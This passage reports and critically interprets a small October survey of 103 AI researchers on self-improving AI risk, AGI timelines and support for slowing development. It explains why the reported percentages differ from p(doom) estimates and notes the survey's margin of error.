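The first survey of researchers after the wave was a small one. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

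- 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.
- 26.2% thought AI systems could already improve themselves in this way.
- 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.
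- 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

Almost four in ten respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. This is probably the same survey, with those who wanted a complete stop included.

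None of the answers Playtech reports is a p(doom). A "major risk" that someone finds plausible might have a probability of 2% or 40%. The 9.7% is the share of people who expect an extremely negative effect, so it is not comparable to the 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023, which was the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who gives such an outcome a 30% chance might well expect things to turn out fine, and so would not be counted in the 9.7%.

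With 103 respondents, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about ten points, not counting any bias from who chose to take part a month after Coxon's post. Most respondents thought the greatest dangers came from how people use AI and its effects on society, rather than from losing control of it. The AI Impacts respondents said much the same in 2024, ranking false information well above a powerful AI with the wrong goals.
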